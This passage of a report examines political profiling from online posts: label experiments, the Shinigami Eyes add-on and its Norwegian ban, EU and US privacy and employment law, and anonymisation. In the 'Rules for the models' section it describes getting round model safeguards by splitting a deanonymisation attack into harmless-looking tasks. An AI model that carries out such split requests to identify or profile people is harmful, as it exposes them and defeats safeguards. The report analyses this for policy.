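The conversations without party labels did not work best, although they should have if labels always set people against each other. Combs and colleagues suggest that a label may help people connect a pleasant conversation with their view of a party, and so revise a stereotype. But they also say the experiment was too small to compare the three versions precisely, and the margins of error overlap almost completely.

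Lacko and Prošek reanalysed the data in 2025, according to FORRT's *Reducing political polarization in the United States with a mobile chat platform*, an entry in an online record of repeated studies. They reproduced the calculations, but with a different statistical method, only two of the results were more likely than no effect. The broader finding about conversation has some support from *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters*, which found a similar benefit in Britain, though a smaller one when the partners disagreed.

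The climate data and chat experiments may have had different results because participants knew more about each other in the chats. Participants who saw an average answer and a party logo had almost nothing but the party to go on, while after a week of messages the partner's party was one fact among many. A recruiter with 200 names or a stranger who opens a map of political opponents is in a position closer to that of the participants in the climate experiment.

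Combs and colleagues also tested only the milder mistake. They told some people that an opponent was an ally, but never told anyone that an ally was an opponent, which is the mistake in Ruth's case.

### Shinigami Eyes

Shinigami Eyes is a free browser add-on that colours the names of accounts and pages on sites such as Reddit, Bluesky and YouTube green if they are labelled "trans-friendly" and red if they are labelled "anti-trans". Its name comes from the Japanese comic *Death Note*, in which certain characters can see a person's name and remaining lifespan by looking at them.

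The developer made the first list of accounts with a mix of manual labelling and machine learning, but the add-on's website doesn't give the share of each. People have done much of the labelling since. Users can now right-click an account to propose a label, which they see at once but others see only after checks that include a human review.

The add-on is meant to protect its users. Its developer, who is transgender, writes that it is easy to guess what openly conservative groups think of trans people but much harder with feminist, lesbian or atheist groups. A trans woman who wants to join a women's reading group could use the colours to avoid one that would throw her out. Most accounts have no colour, so the add-on doesn't assign everyone to a side.

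Its written rules are also more careful than many classifiers. Under these rules, users should not mark someone as anti-trans for being conservative, defending free speech or being uninformed, or just for liking an anti-trans page that is mainly about something else. A classifier that works from likes could easily treat such a like as evidence.

One side of a dispute chose the categories. The rules treat phrases such as "protecting women's spaces" as coded hostility to trans people. Some people who use those phrases would say they have a view about single-sex spaces and are not hostile to anyone.

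The storage method can also colour someone whom nobody has labelled. Shinigami Eyes keeps its list as a Bloom filter, which works like a long row of switches that all start in the off position. To add an account, the software puts its name through several formulas, each of which picks one switch, and turns those switches on. To check an account later, it finds the same switches and colours the account if they are all on. An account that nobody has listed will pass this test if other accounts happen to have turned on all of its switches. The chance of that is about

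(1 − e^(−k × n ÷ m))^k

where k is the number of switches per account, n is the number of accounts on the list and m is the total number of switches. With seven switches per account and ten times as many switches as accounts, it would be 0.8%, or eight wrongly coloured accounts for every 1,000 that nobody had listed. These settings are only an illustration, and the developer says that there should be very few such errors. The method has one advantage for the people on the list, which is that nobody can print it out and pass it around. But anyone who already has a name can still check its colour.

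Complaints about mislabelling mostly concern the people who propose the labels. On the Chrome Web Store, one Shinigami Eyes user asked whether there was any way to find out why a longtime follower had turned red. A representative of an online gaming group wrote that a former member, banned for doxxing someone, was using the add-on to portray the group as transphobic. In the user review *Recenzie doplnku Shinigami Eyes*, Yugi reported red labels on several harmless accounts of intersex and nonbinary people. In *Recensioni per Shinigami Eyes*, Mx_T4t0 complained that trans men had also received them for discussing the prejudice they face. These complaints are unverified, so they don't show how common such mistakes are.

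In a reply on a review page, the developer of Shinigami Eyes said that transmasculine and intersex people were welcome but should not use the phrase "AFAB trans woman". AFAB stands for "assigned female at birth", and the developer argued that the phrase pushes trans women into describing themselves as male. If users apply this rule, they can mark a trans person red for using the phrase in an argument among trans people. The add-on began as a way to spot hostile outsiders, but its red label can now also mark members of the group it was meant to protect.

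### The Norwegian ban

In 2021 a Norwegian radio programme raised concerns about the add-on Shinigami Eyes, and the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Norway (EFN) then complained to the country's data protection regulator. According to EDRi's *Electronic Frontier Norway (EFN) reports “Shinigami Eyes” to the Norwegian DPA*, EFN argued that the add-on broke the European rule against recording people's political views and beliefs. EFN also objected that nobody knew who ran the database, how the editing worked or how a person could get off the list.

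EFN also saw a danger to the people marked green. Users can mark trans people as trans-friendly without their consent, and a harasser could use the green names as a list of trans people and supporters to target. EFN presented this as a risk and did not describe a case of it happening.

The regulator, Datatilsynet, banned the add-on in June 2022 for two reasons, neither of which depended on whether the labels were accurate. It found "no legal basis" for processing the personal data, according to IAPP's *Norway DPA announces ban on browser tool marking internet users* (2022). It also found that the add-on gave users too little information about how it collected and processed data, according to MLex's *Browser extension Shinigami Eyes banned by Norwegian data watchdog* (2022).

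The ban did not fully satisfy WDI Norge, one of the groups that had asked for it. WDI Norge is a feminist group that believes a person's sex can't change, and it says the add-on brands women for holding that belief. A spokeswoman told 4W, a feminist site sympathetic to the group, that the regulator had wrongly treated the add-on's purpose as legitimate (*Internet App Targeting Women Banned in Norway*). If the group's account is right, the regulator objected to how the developer handled people's data and accepted that trans people may want to know whom to avoid.

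The ban seems to have had little effect on the add-on. A user complained in December 2022 that the developer had not complied. The Chrome Web Store's *Shinigami Eyes* page later showed 60,000 users and an update from October 2024, and the *Shinigami Eyes* page on ExtScope, which tracks browser add-ons, showed the same number for June 2026. These figures cover all countries, so they don't show how many people still use it in Norway.

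### Whether labels cause the hostility

The evidence so far shows that people treat others differently when they see a label. It doesn't show that profiling has made societies more divided, and there are good reasons to doubt that profiling is a main cause. Americans of different parties were hostile to each other long before anyone could buy a list of inferred opinions, and they can learn how their relatives vote without software. *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization* cites research showing that Americans cut short Thanksgiving dinners with people from the other party and avoid dating them.

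Labels can also keep people out of fights. In the survey by Martel and colleagues, a key reason people gave for blocking an account was that they didn't want to see any of its posts. If an angry stranger blocks Ruth instead of replying to her, both may be better off. In a study of about 6.1 million Reddit replies, Alkiek and colleagues found that people received fewer toxic replies in forums where their political tag was visible. They suggest that people are less likely to react in anger when they know in advance that they are talking to an opponent. But forums with tags often have strict civility rules, which may explain the difference.

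The same study found more toxicity in replies between conservatives and liberals than the writers' politics and the forum alone would explain. Its introduction says that liberals replying to conservatives were the most toxic, but its results section says that conservatives were more toxic when replying to liberals.

Another objection is that in the experiments on Twitter, Reddit, climate data and chat, nobody saw a label that they knew a model had assigned. In the Twitter experiments, the accounts announced their own party, and on Reddit people chose their own tags. A label that a machine guessed might have less effect, because readers could doubt it, or more, because it seems to reveal something the person was hiding.

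The closest evidence comes from Combs and colleagues, whose app showed some people a false party label. Participants had no reason to doubt it, and it had about the same effect as a true one. This suggests an inaccurate label can affect how people respond, at least if they trust its source. The hiring experiments also support this, since participants offered lower wages to workers they knew only from a short profile that named a party. Alkiek and colleagues warn that an incorrect public label could lead others to ostracise someone for views they don't hold, but didn't test this.

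Displaying a guess could also produce evidence that seems to confirm it. Suppose a social network wrongly puts "Democrat" on the profile of Ruth, a Republican, and she follows 100 Republicans and 100 Democrats. The gap and the ratio in the first Twitter experiment imply that roughly 14% of people follow back someone from their own party and 5% follow back someone from the other. If people responded to the network's guess as they did to those profiles, about 14 Democrats and 5 Republicans would follow her back. With the right label, she would get about 14 Republicans and 5 Democrats. Because her new followers would include nearly three Democrats for every Republican, a model that used them to predict her party would become more confident in the wrong label.

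This is only a calculation, because nobody has tested whether people respond to a machine's guess in that way. In Aldayel and Magdy's study, the accounts a person followed were a better clue than the person's followers. The effect would probably be smaller for someone like Ruth, whose friends from church know her well enough to ignore the label, than for someone who knows most of their contacts only online.

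## Law, platform rules and technical protection

In most of the United States, a company that labels Ruth a Democrat doesn't have to tell her. If she moved to Rotterdam, European law would treat the company's guess about her politics almost as strictly as a statement she had made herself. Platforms and AI companies also have their own rules in both places. Each rule helps only at the step it covers, so a ban on copying Ruth's posts doesn't stop a recruiter who already has them from using them.

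### Copying the posts

Social networks ban scraping, the bulk copying of their pages with software, and sometimes sue over it. In January 2023 Meta, which owns Facebook, sued Voyager Labs, a surveillance company with police customers. Meta alleged that the company had used more than 38,000 fake accounts to collect data from over 600,000 Facebook users.

Platforms have a much weaker case against someone who scrapes public pages without logging in. Their terms are a contract, and a person without an account may not have agreed to it. In 2022 a US federal appeals court found that scraping public LinkedIn pages probably didn't break the federal law against computer hacking. In January 2024 a judge ruled that Meta's terms did not prohibit Bright Data, a company that collects web data, from scraping public Facebook and Instagram pages while logged out.

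Lermen and colleagues also recommend technical barriers, such as limiting how fast anyone can download user data and restricting bulk exports. Du and colleagues' system, for example, downloaded posts ten at a time, and the average Reddit user in their study had 857 posts, so collecting one person's posts took about 86 requests. At that rate, a limit of 1,000 requests a day would mean that copying a forum with 1,000 members took nearly three months, but a stalker could still download all of Ruth's posts the same day.

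These limits also stop researchers. Twitter ended free access to its data interface in 2023, and Reddit began to charge heavy users that year. The platforms still have all the data, so outsiders mostly lose the ability to check how the platforms use it. The EU's main law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, partly addresses this problem, but the United States has no equivalent. Since October 2025, the EU law has let researchers vetted by a regulator request internal data from the largest platforms to study risks to society, such as harm to elections.

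Researchers disagree about whether to publish people's posts. Sucu and colleagues link to a public copy of their forum data, which originally held 77,854 posts by 408 users, along with the politics many of the users had declared. Lermen and colleagues released neither their matching code nor their processed data. They argued that the code would make it trivial to attack people who really are anonymous, and that the data came from real people.

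Withholding data hinders research. Nobody else can rerun Lermen and colleagues' test on the same users, whereas Sucu and colleagues could compare their result with one from 2008 because both teams used data from the same forum. Sucu and colleagues also needed each writer's other posts to build the profiles that made their models more accurate. Researchers need personal data to expose bad profiling too. Joseph and colleagues could show that tweets and survey answers disagree only because they knew which tweets and answers came from the same person.

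### Hiding the clues

Ruth could try to rewrite her posts. Wang and Feamster asked their 240 participants to rewrite short texts so that a model could no longer infer a particular fact about the writer. This worked in 28% of cases, which was better than Rescriber, a tool that finds and replaces personal details, but worse than ChatGPT. Most people paraphrased, which was the least effective method. Making the text vaguer worked better.

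If Ruth changes "My Rivian broke down outside church" to "My electric pickup died after the Sunday service", the new wording still suggests that she drives an electric pickup and goes to church. Changing it to "My truck broke down at the weekend" would remove both clues.

Deleting names does not reliably prevent identification. Lermen and colleagues' agent identified two thirds of the Hacker News users after their names and links were removed, using their interests and the institutions they mentioned. Staab and colleagues had already proposed a stronger method, in which one model guesses the writer's attributes and explains its reasoning, and another rewrites the passages that revealed them. After several rounds, the text revealed less and was more useful to readers than the same text processed by commercial anonymising software. But Lermen and colleagues point out that even such methods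 leave some signals behind.

Rewriting posts has a further problem when it is used to hide political views, because the clue is often the point of the post. A researcher studying what drivers think of electric trucks learns nothing from a post rewritten as "My truck broke down at the weekend". Rewriting also doesn't change which accounts Ruth follows, and Aldayel and Magdy found that those predicted a stance about as well as a tweet on the subject. She would also have to find the right posts, and could edit dozens while missing the two or three that a model bases its prediction on.

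### Rules for the models

OpenAI's usage policies forbid customers to classify people by their social behaviour or personal traits, including by profiling them or inferring sensitive attributes. OpenAI has enforced them, for instance by banning users who wanted sales material for a protest-monitoring tool, although those users had more or less described the project to OpenAI themselves.

Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can catch more careful attackers. Their system splits an attack into summarising profiles, searching for similar ones and ranking the results, which are the same kinds of request that a firm makes when it sorts customer reviews. Li had earlier got round a model's safeguards by breaking the job into harmless-looking tasks, and identified 6 of 24 scientists. Refusals may still stop some attempts. Lermen and colleagues' agent named nobody in 22 of the 33 interviews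 it examined, and it refused in some of those cases.

Political labeling is even harder to police, since a user can request it in one sentence. A campaign might ask which party a text sounds closer to just to test its own leaflet. A provider could look for customers who send that question thousands of times with different people's posts, but a pollster who wanted only the totals would do the same. A model that refused all such requests would also have blocked the experiment by Lee and colleagues, which showed how much people's ordinary conversations reveal. Providers also cannot refuse requests from someone who runs Llama-3.1-8B on their own computer.

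Platforms have similar rules for outside developers. X's developer policy has long barred them from inferring an individual user's political affiliation or beliefs, while allowing them to analyse posts in aggregate. The rule matches what most stance researchers say they want. A court could enforce it against a developer, but it doesn't stop people who scrape the site, and it doesn't bind X itself, whose published code lets Grok tag each post as left, right or neutral.

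Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned systems that use biometric data, such as a person's face or voice, to infer their political opinions, religion or sexual orientation. The ban does not cover inference from text, follows or Likes. In 2021 Kosinski reported that facial recognition could tell the conservative from the liberal in 72% of pairs of faces, each with one of both. In 2013 his team's model had scored 85% on the same kind of test using Facebook Likes, on a different sample. The law therefore bans what seems to be the less accurate method. One defence of this difference is that people can leave Facebook but cannot easily change or hide their faces.

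The AI Act also bans some forms of social scoring, in which someone rates people by their behaviour or predicted traits and then treats them badly in an unrelated part of life. A landlord might break this rule by turning away an applicant because of a loyalty score built from her posts. Labelling her once as a supporter of a party, without scoring her over time, probably wouldn't break it.

### Letting a model decline to answer

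A developer can reduce false labels by letting the model answer "none" when the evidence is weak. Niu and Zhang found that this mostly replaces one kind of error with another. Prompts that urged caution made models less likely to report opposition where there was none, but more likely to miss real opposition. Prompts that encouraged models to look for implied meaning had the opposite effect.

How often "none" is the right answer depends on the texts. GPT-4o-mini gave it for 54.5% of tweets that scored between 0.7 and 0.8 on Niu and Zhang's index of difficulty, and for 75% of those above 0.8. Many of those tweets expressed a stance indirectly, so "none" was often wrong. In their other collection, which covered many more subjects, many of the hardest texts expressed no stance.

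A wrong "none" label does Ruth almost no harm, but it can distort a researcher's results, because the people a model leaves unlabelled differ from the rest. Suppose 500 people support a truck tax and 500 oppose it, and half of the opponents are sarcastic. If the model labels 200 of the sarcastic opponents "none" and everyone else correctly, it counts 500 supporters and 300 opponents, so an even split looks like 62.5% support. The researcher can reduce this error by having people read a sample of the unlabelled posts.

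Whether a model abstains also depends on the profiler's cooperation. Lee and colleagues' prompt asked for one of two party names, and anyone else can leave out "none" as an answer.

### A guess about someone's politics in European law

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits processing special categories of personal data, including data that reveal political opinions or religious beliefs, unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, data that the person has manifestly made public, and some research that a law authorises with safeguards.

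The GDPR left open whether an inferred opinion counts as special category data, which is subject to stricter rules. The Court of Justice of the EU addressed this question in *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022). Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to file declarations of interests that named their spouses or partners, and it published the declarations online. A partner's name can show a person's sexual orientation. The court held that the stricter rules cover data "liable indirectly to reveal" such facts, as quoted in *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, a summary by the law firm Matheson.

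In a 2023 case about Meta, the court added that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, so Ruth's false label would have the same protection as a true one. The court also limited the exception for public data. A Like counts as public only if the user has knowingly chosen settings that show it to everyone. Even then, Ruth would have published only the Like, not the opinion a model inferred from it.

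A partner's name is much stronger evidence of sexual orientation than a liking for "Hello Kitty", which Kosinski and colleagues found more often among Democrats, is of political views. If Article 9 of the GDPR covers every fact from which somebody could guess at a person's politics, a shop's list of Hello Kitty customers is sensitive data. Companies can fairly complain that the limit is unclear, but a profiler who writes "Democrat" beside a name is clearly covered.

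Austria's postal service used an algorithm to estimate Austrians' affinity for political parties from social and demographic criteria, not from their posts. One man took offence when he learned that it had assigned him a high affinity for a particular party, and he sued for €1,000, although the company had not shared the estimate with anyone else. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle a person to compensation. Claimants must show that they suffered harm, but the harm need not reach any minimum level of seriousness.

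People need to know they have been profiled before they can sue. The GDPR gives them the right to ask a company what data it holds on them, but they first have to guess which company to ask. Regulators mostly can't reach people who run lists anonymously. Shinigami Eyes, for example, remained available after the Norwegian regulator banned it. A separate EU law covers police forces and lets them process data on political opinions only when strictly necessary.

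### The attempt to narrow the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission nearly proposed to remove most of this protection. A leaked draft of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's technology laws, limited the stricter rules to data that "directly reveals" a person's politics, health or similar matters. It expressly excluded anything that had to be worked out by comparison or deduction, according to the news site PYMNTS. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* explains that the stricter rules would still have covered a statement such as "I support the EPP", a European party, but not an opinion inferred from someone's browsing. Ruth never posts about politics, so Article 9 would not have protected a political profile of her.

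The Commission dropped the idea before publishing the package on 19 November, as Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*. The published version instead added conditions under which companies may process sensitive data, including for AI, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*.

EU governments agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026. They would keep the current definition of personal data and allow companies to train AI models on sensitive data with safeguards, according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Companies with a "legitimate interest" could train on personal data without consent, though people could object, as Rudl (2026) explains in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Germany, Austria and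 Estonia voted against the position. The position isn't law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027, and any line could still change in the negotiations that follow, Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Daten-Omnibus*.

The rule on inferred opinions has survived so far. The training rules also matter for profiling, because models probably learn from people's posts which tastes go with which party. A company that trained a model on people's posts under the new rules would still need an exception under Article 9 to label Ruth, but anyone who downloaded the model could label her without the company's knowledge.

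### Counting views without naming people

Researchers who want to know how common a view is don't need to keep a label for anyone. They can even get the total right with a classifier that is wrong about most of the people it flags. If they know the classifier's recall (r) and the share of non-holders whom it flags by mistake (f), then

true share = (share flagged − f) ÷ (r − f)

In the earlier example of a million accounts, r was 90%, f was 10%, and the classifier flagged 108,000 people, or 10.8%. The formula gives (0.108 − 0.1) ÷ (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.01, or 1%, which is the true share.

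The researchers need to know the classifier's error rates very accurately when the view is rare. If 1% of people held the view and the classifier flagged 9.5% of non-holders, but the researchers assumed it flagged 10%, they would estimate that 0.4% of people held the view. If 40% of people held it, the same error would give an estimate of 39.6%.

Totals can also reveal individuals' views. Suppose a study reports that 12 of a forum's 40 members oppose the school board, and a month later, after Ruth has joined, that 13 of 41 do. If nobody else has changed, readers can tell that the study counted Ruth as an opponent. Researchers can prevent this by leaving out small groups or by adding a small random number to each count. An error of about three people hides Ruth and barely affects a count of 4,000, but it makes the figures for a small forum almost useless, and small communities are often the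 ones researchers know least about. Lermen and colleagues add that such techniques were made for tables and do not protect people when researchers release their raw posts.

Some research needs individual records. Alkiek and colleagues followed individual Reddit users over time to find the 2,076 who had changed sides. Monthly totals would have hidden most of them, because people who moved left would cancel out people who moved right. A reasonable compromise is to keep the individual records private and publish the totals, though this relies on the researchers' security and good faith.

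### Political advertising

European law is strictest about adverts. The Digital Services Act bars online platforms from showing people adverts based on profiling with special category data. In February 2024 the digital rights network EDRi and others complained that advertisers on LinkedIn could target users by the groups they had joined. LinkedIn removed that option in the EU in June. Kitchener and colleagues used similar information to infer Reddit users' politics.

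A separate EU law, Regulation 2024/900, has applied to political adverts since October 2025. Advertisers may use personal data to target these adverts online only if they collected it from the person concerned and that person gave explicit consent specifically for political advertising. The law also forbids profiling with special category data. Meta and Google responded by ending political advertising in the EU. Parties may lose little without targeting, since Hackenburg and Margetts found that a good general message did at least as well as targeted ones. The loss of paid adverts on the largest networks probably hurts new parties most, because they have few followers they can reach for free.

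The Commission has itself broken the rules on political data. In 2023 it ran posts on X to win support in the Netherlands for its proposed law against child abuse material online, which critics call "chat control" because it could require scans of private messages. The Commission chose a list of terms that included "brexit", "Marine Le Pen", "Giorgia Meloni" and "Christian", and told X not to show the posts to people interested in them. X's advertising system matched users to the terms.

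noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation, complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions. In December 2024 the supervisor found that the Commission had unlawfully processed data about people's political views, without their explicit consent or any other legal basis. The Commission was responsible even though the matching took place on X. The supervisor issued a reprimand and no fine, because the Commission had already stopped. noyb also filed a complaint against X with the Dutch regulator in 2023.

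The terms were crude, since someone interested in "brexit" could support or oppose it, and many Christians vote for the left. The Commission still lost, which is consistent with the Court of Justice's view that accuracy does not matter. But the case depended on a complaint by a specialist organisation, and people who are not shown an advert are unlikely to notice and complain.

Neither advertising law covers the ordinary ranking of posts. If X used Grok's political tags to choose the posts in Ruth's feed, neither law would apply, though Article 9 might.

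### Jobs and homes

A private employer in the United States can usually reject a job applicant for being a Democrat, or for seeming to be one. The First Amendment restricts the government, not private employers, and the main federal law against job discrimination covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin but not political affiliation. A few places do ban private employers from discriminating by party.

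| Place | What employers may not hold against an applicant | Would it cover Ruth's false label? |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, D.C. | Party affiliation, actual or perceived | Yes |
| Seattle | Political ideology, including views that belong to no party | Probably |
| New York State | Running for office, campaigning or raising political funds outside work | Probably not, as she has done none of these |

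The laws in Washington and Seattle also apply to housing.

Ruth's best chance of seeing her label is under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law on background checks. If a school pays a screening firm to report on her, the school needs her written permission. Before it rejects her because of the report, it must give her a copy, and she can dispute mistakes. In 2011, Federal Trade Commission staff took the view that the act applied to a firm that screened applicants' social media. But the act doesn't apply if the school's own recruiter pastes her posts into a chatbot. Cheap models therefore make it easier for employers to screen applicants without giving them these protections.

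California's privacy law counts inferences about a person's attitudes as personal information, and in 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people can ask larger businesses to disclose these inferences. The law's list of especially sensitive data includes religious beliefs and union membership but not political opinions.

In Rotterdam, Ruth could rely on Dutch law, which forbids employers to discriminate by political opinion. EU-wide employment law covers "religion or belief", which does not include party politics. The GDPR adds a right, with a few exceptions, not to face important decisions made solely by software. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a firm that scores job applicants for recruiters, even if a recruiter makes the final decision. The Commission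 also wanted to rewrite this right in the Digital Omnibus, but the member states' first draft appears to have dropped the changes, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

These rights are hard to use against a recruiter who looks at Ruth's account for a minute and tells nobody. Article 9 protects Ruth from profiling, but it also makes it difficult to collect data on which parties applicants support. Auditors need that data to compare rejection rates, so discrimination against people like her is harder to prove.

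### Government files and private lists

In the United States, the constitutional rules on government profiling are in dispute. Two federal judges have ruled against deporting foreigners for their opinions, while the Board of Immigration Appeals has allowed it. The Privacy Act of 1974 bars federal agencies from keeping records of how citizens and permanent residents exercise their First Amendment rights, unless a statute or the person concerned authorises it or the records are relevant to authorised law enforcement. ICE is a law enforcement agency and says it is looking for threats to its staff, so it will probably rely on the law enforcement exception for its reports on "negative references".

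The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have stopped US government agencies from buying some kinds of personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The House of Representatives passed it in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. The bill would have done little about posts that anyone can read.

The First Amendment also protects people who make lists of other people. In 2011 the Supreme Court treated the sale and use of data about doctors' prescriptions as speech, and struck down a Vermont law that restricted it. Data brokers would challenge an American version of Article 9 on the same grounds, as would people such as Jennica Pounds, who could argue that a map of public information about socialists is political speech. Prosecutors can act against a person who publishes someone's address in order to provoke an attack, but they would have a much weaker case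 against a person who publishes only someone's name and a guess about their views.
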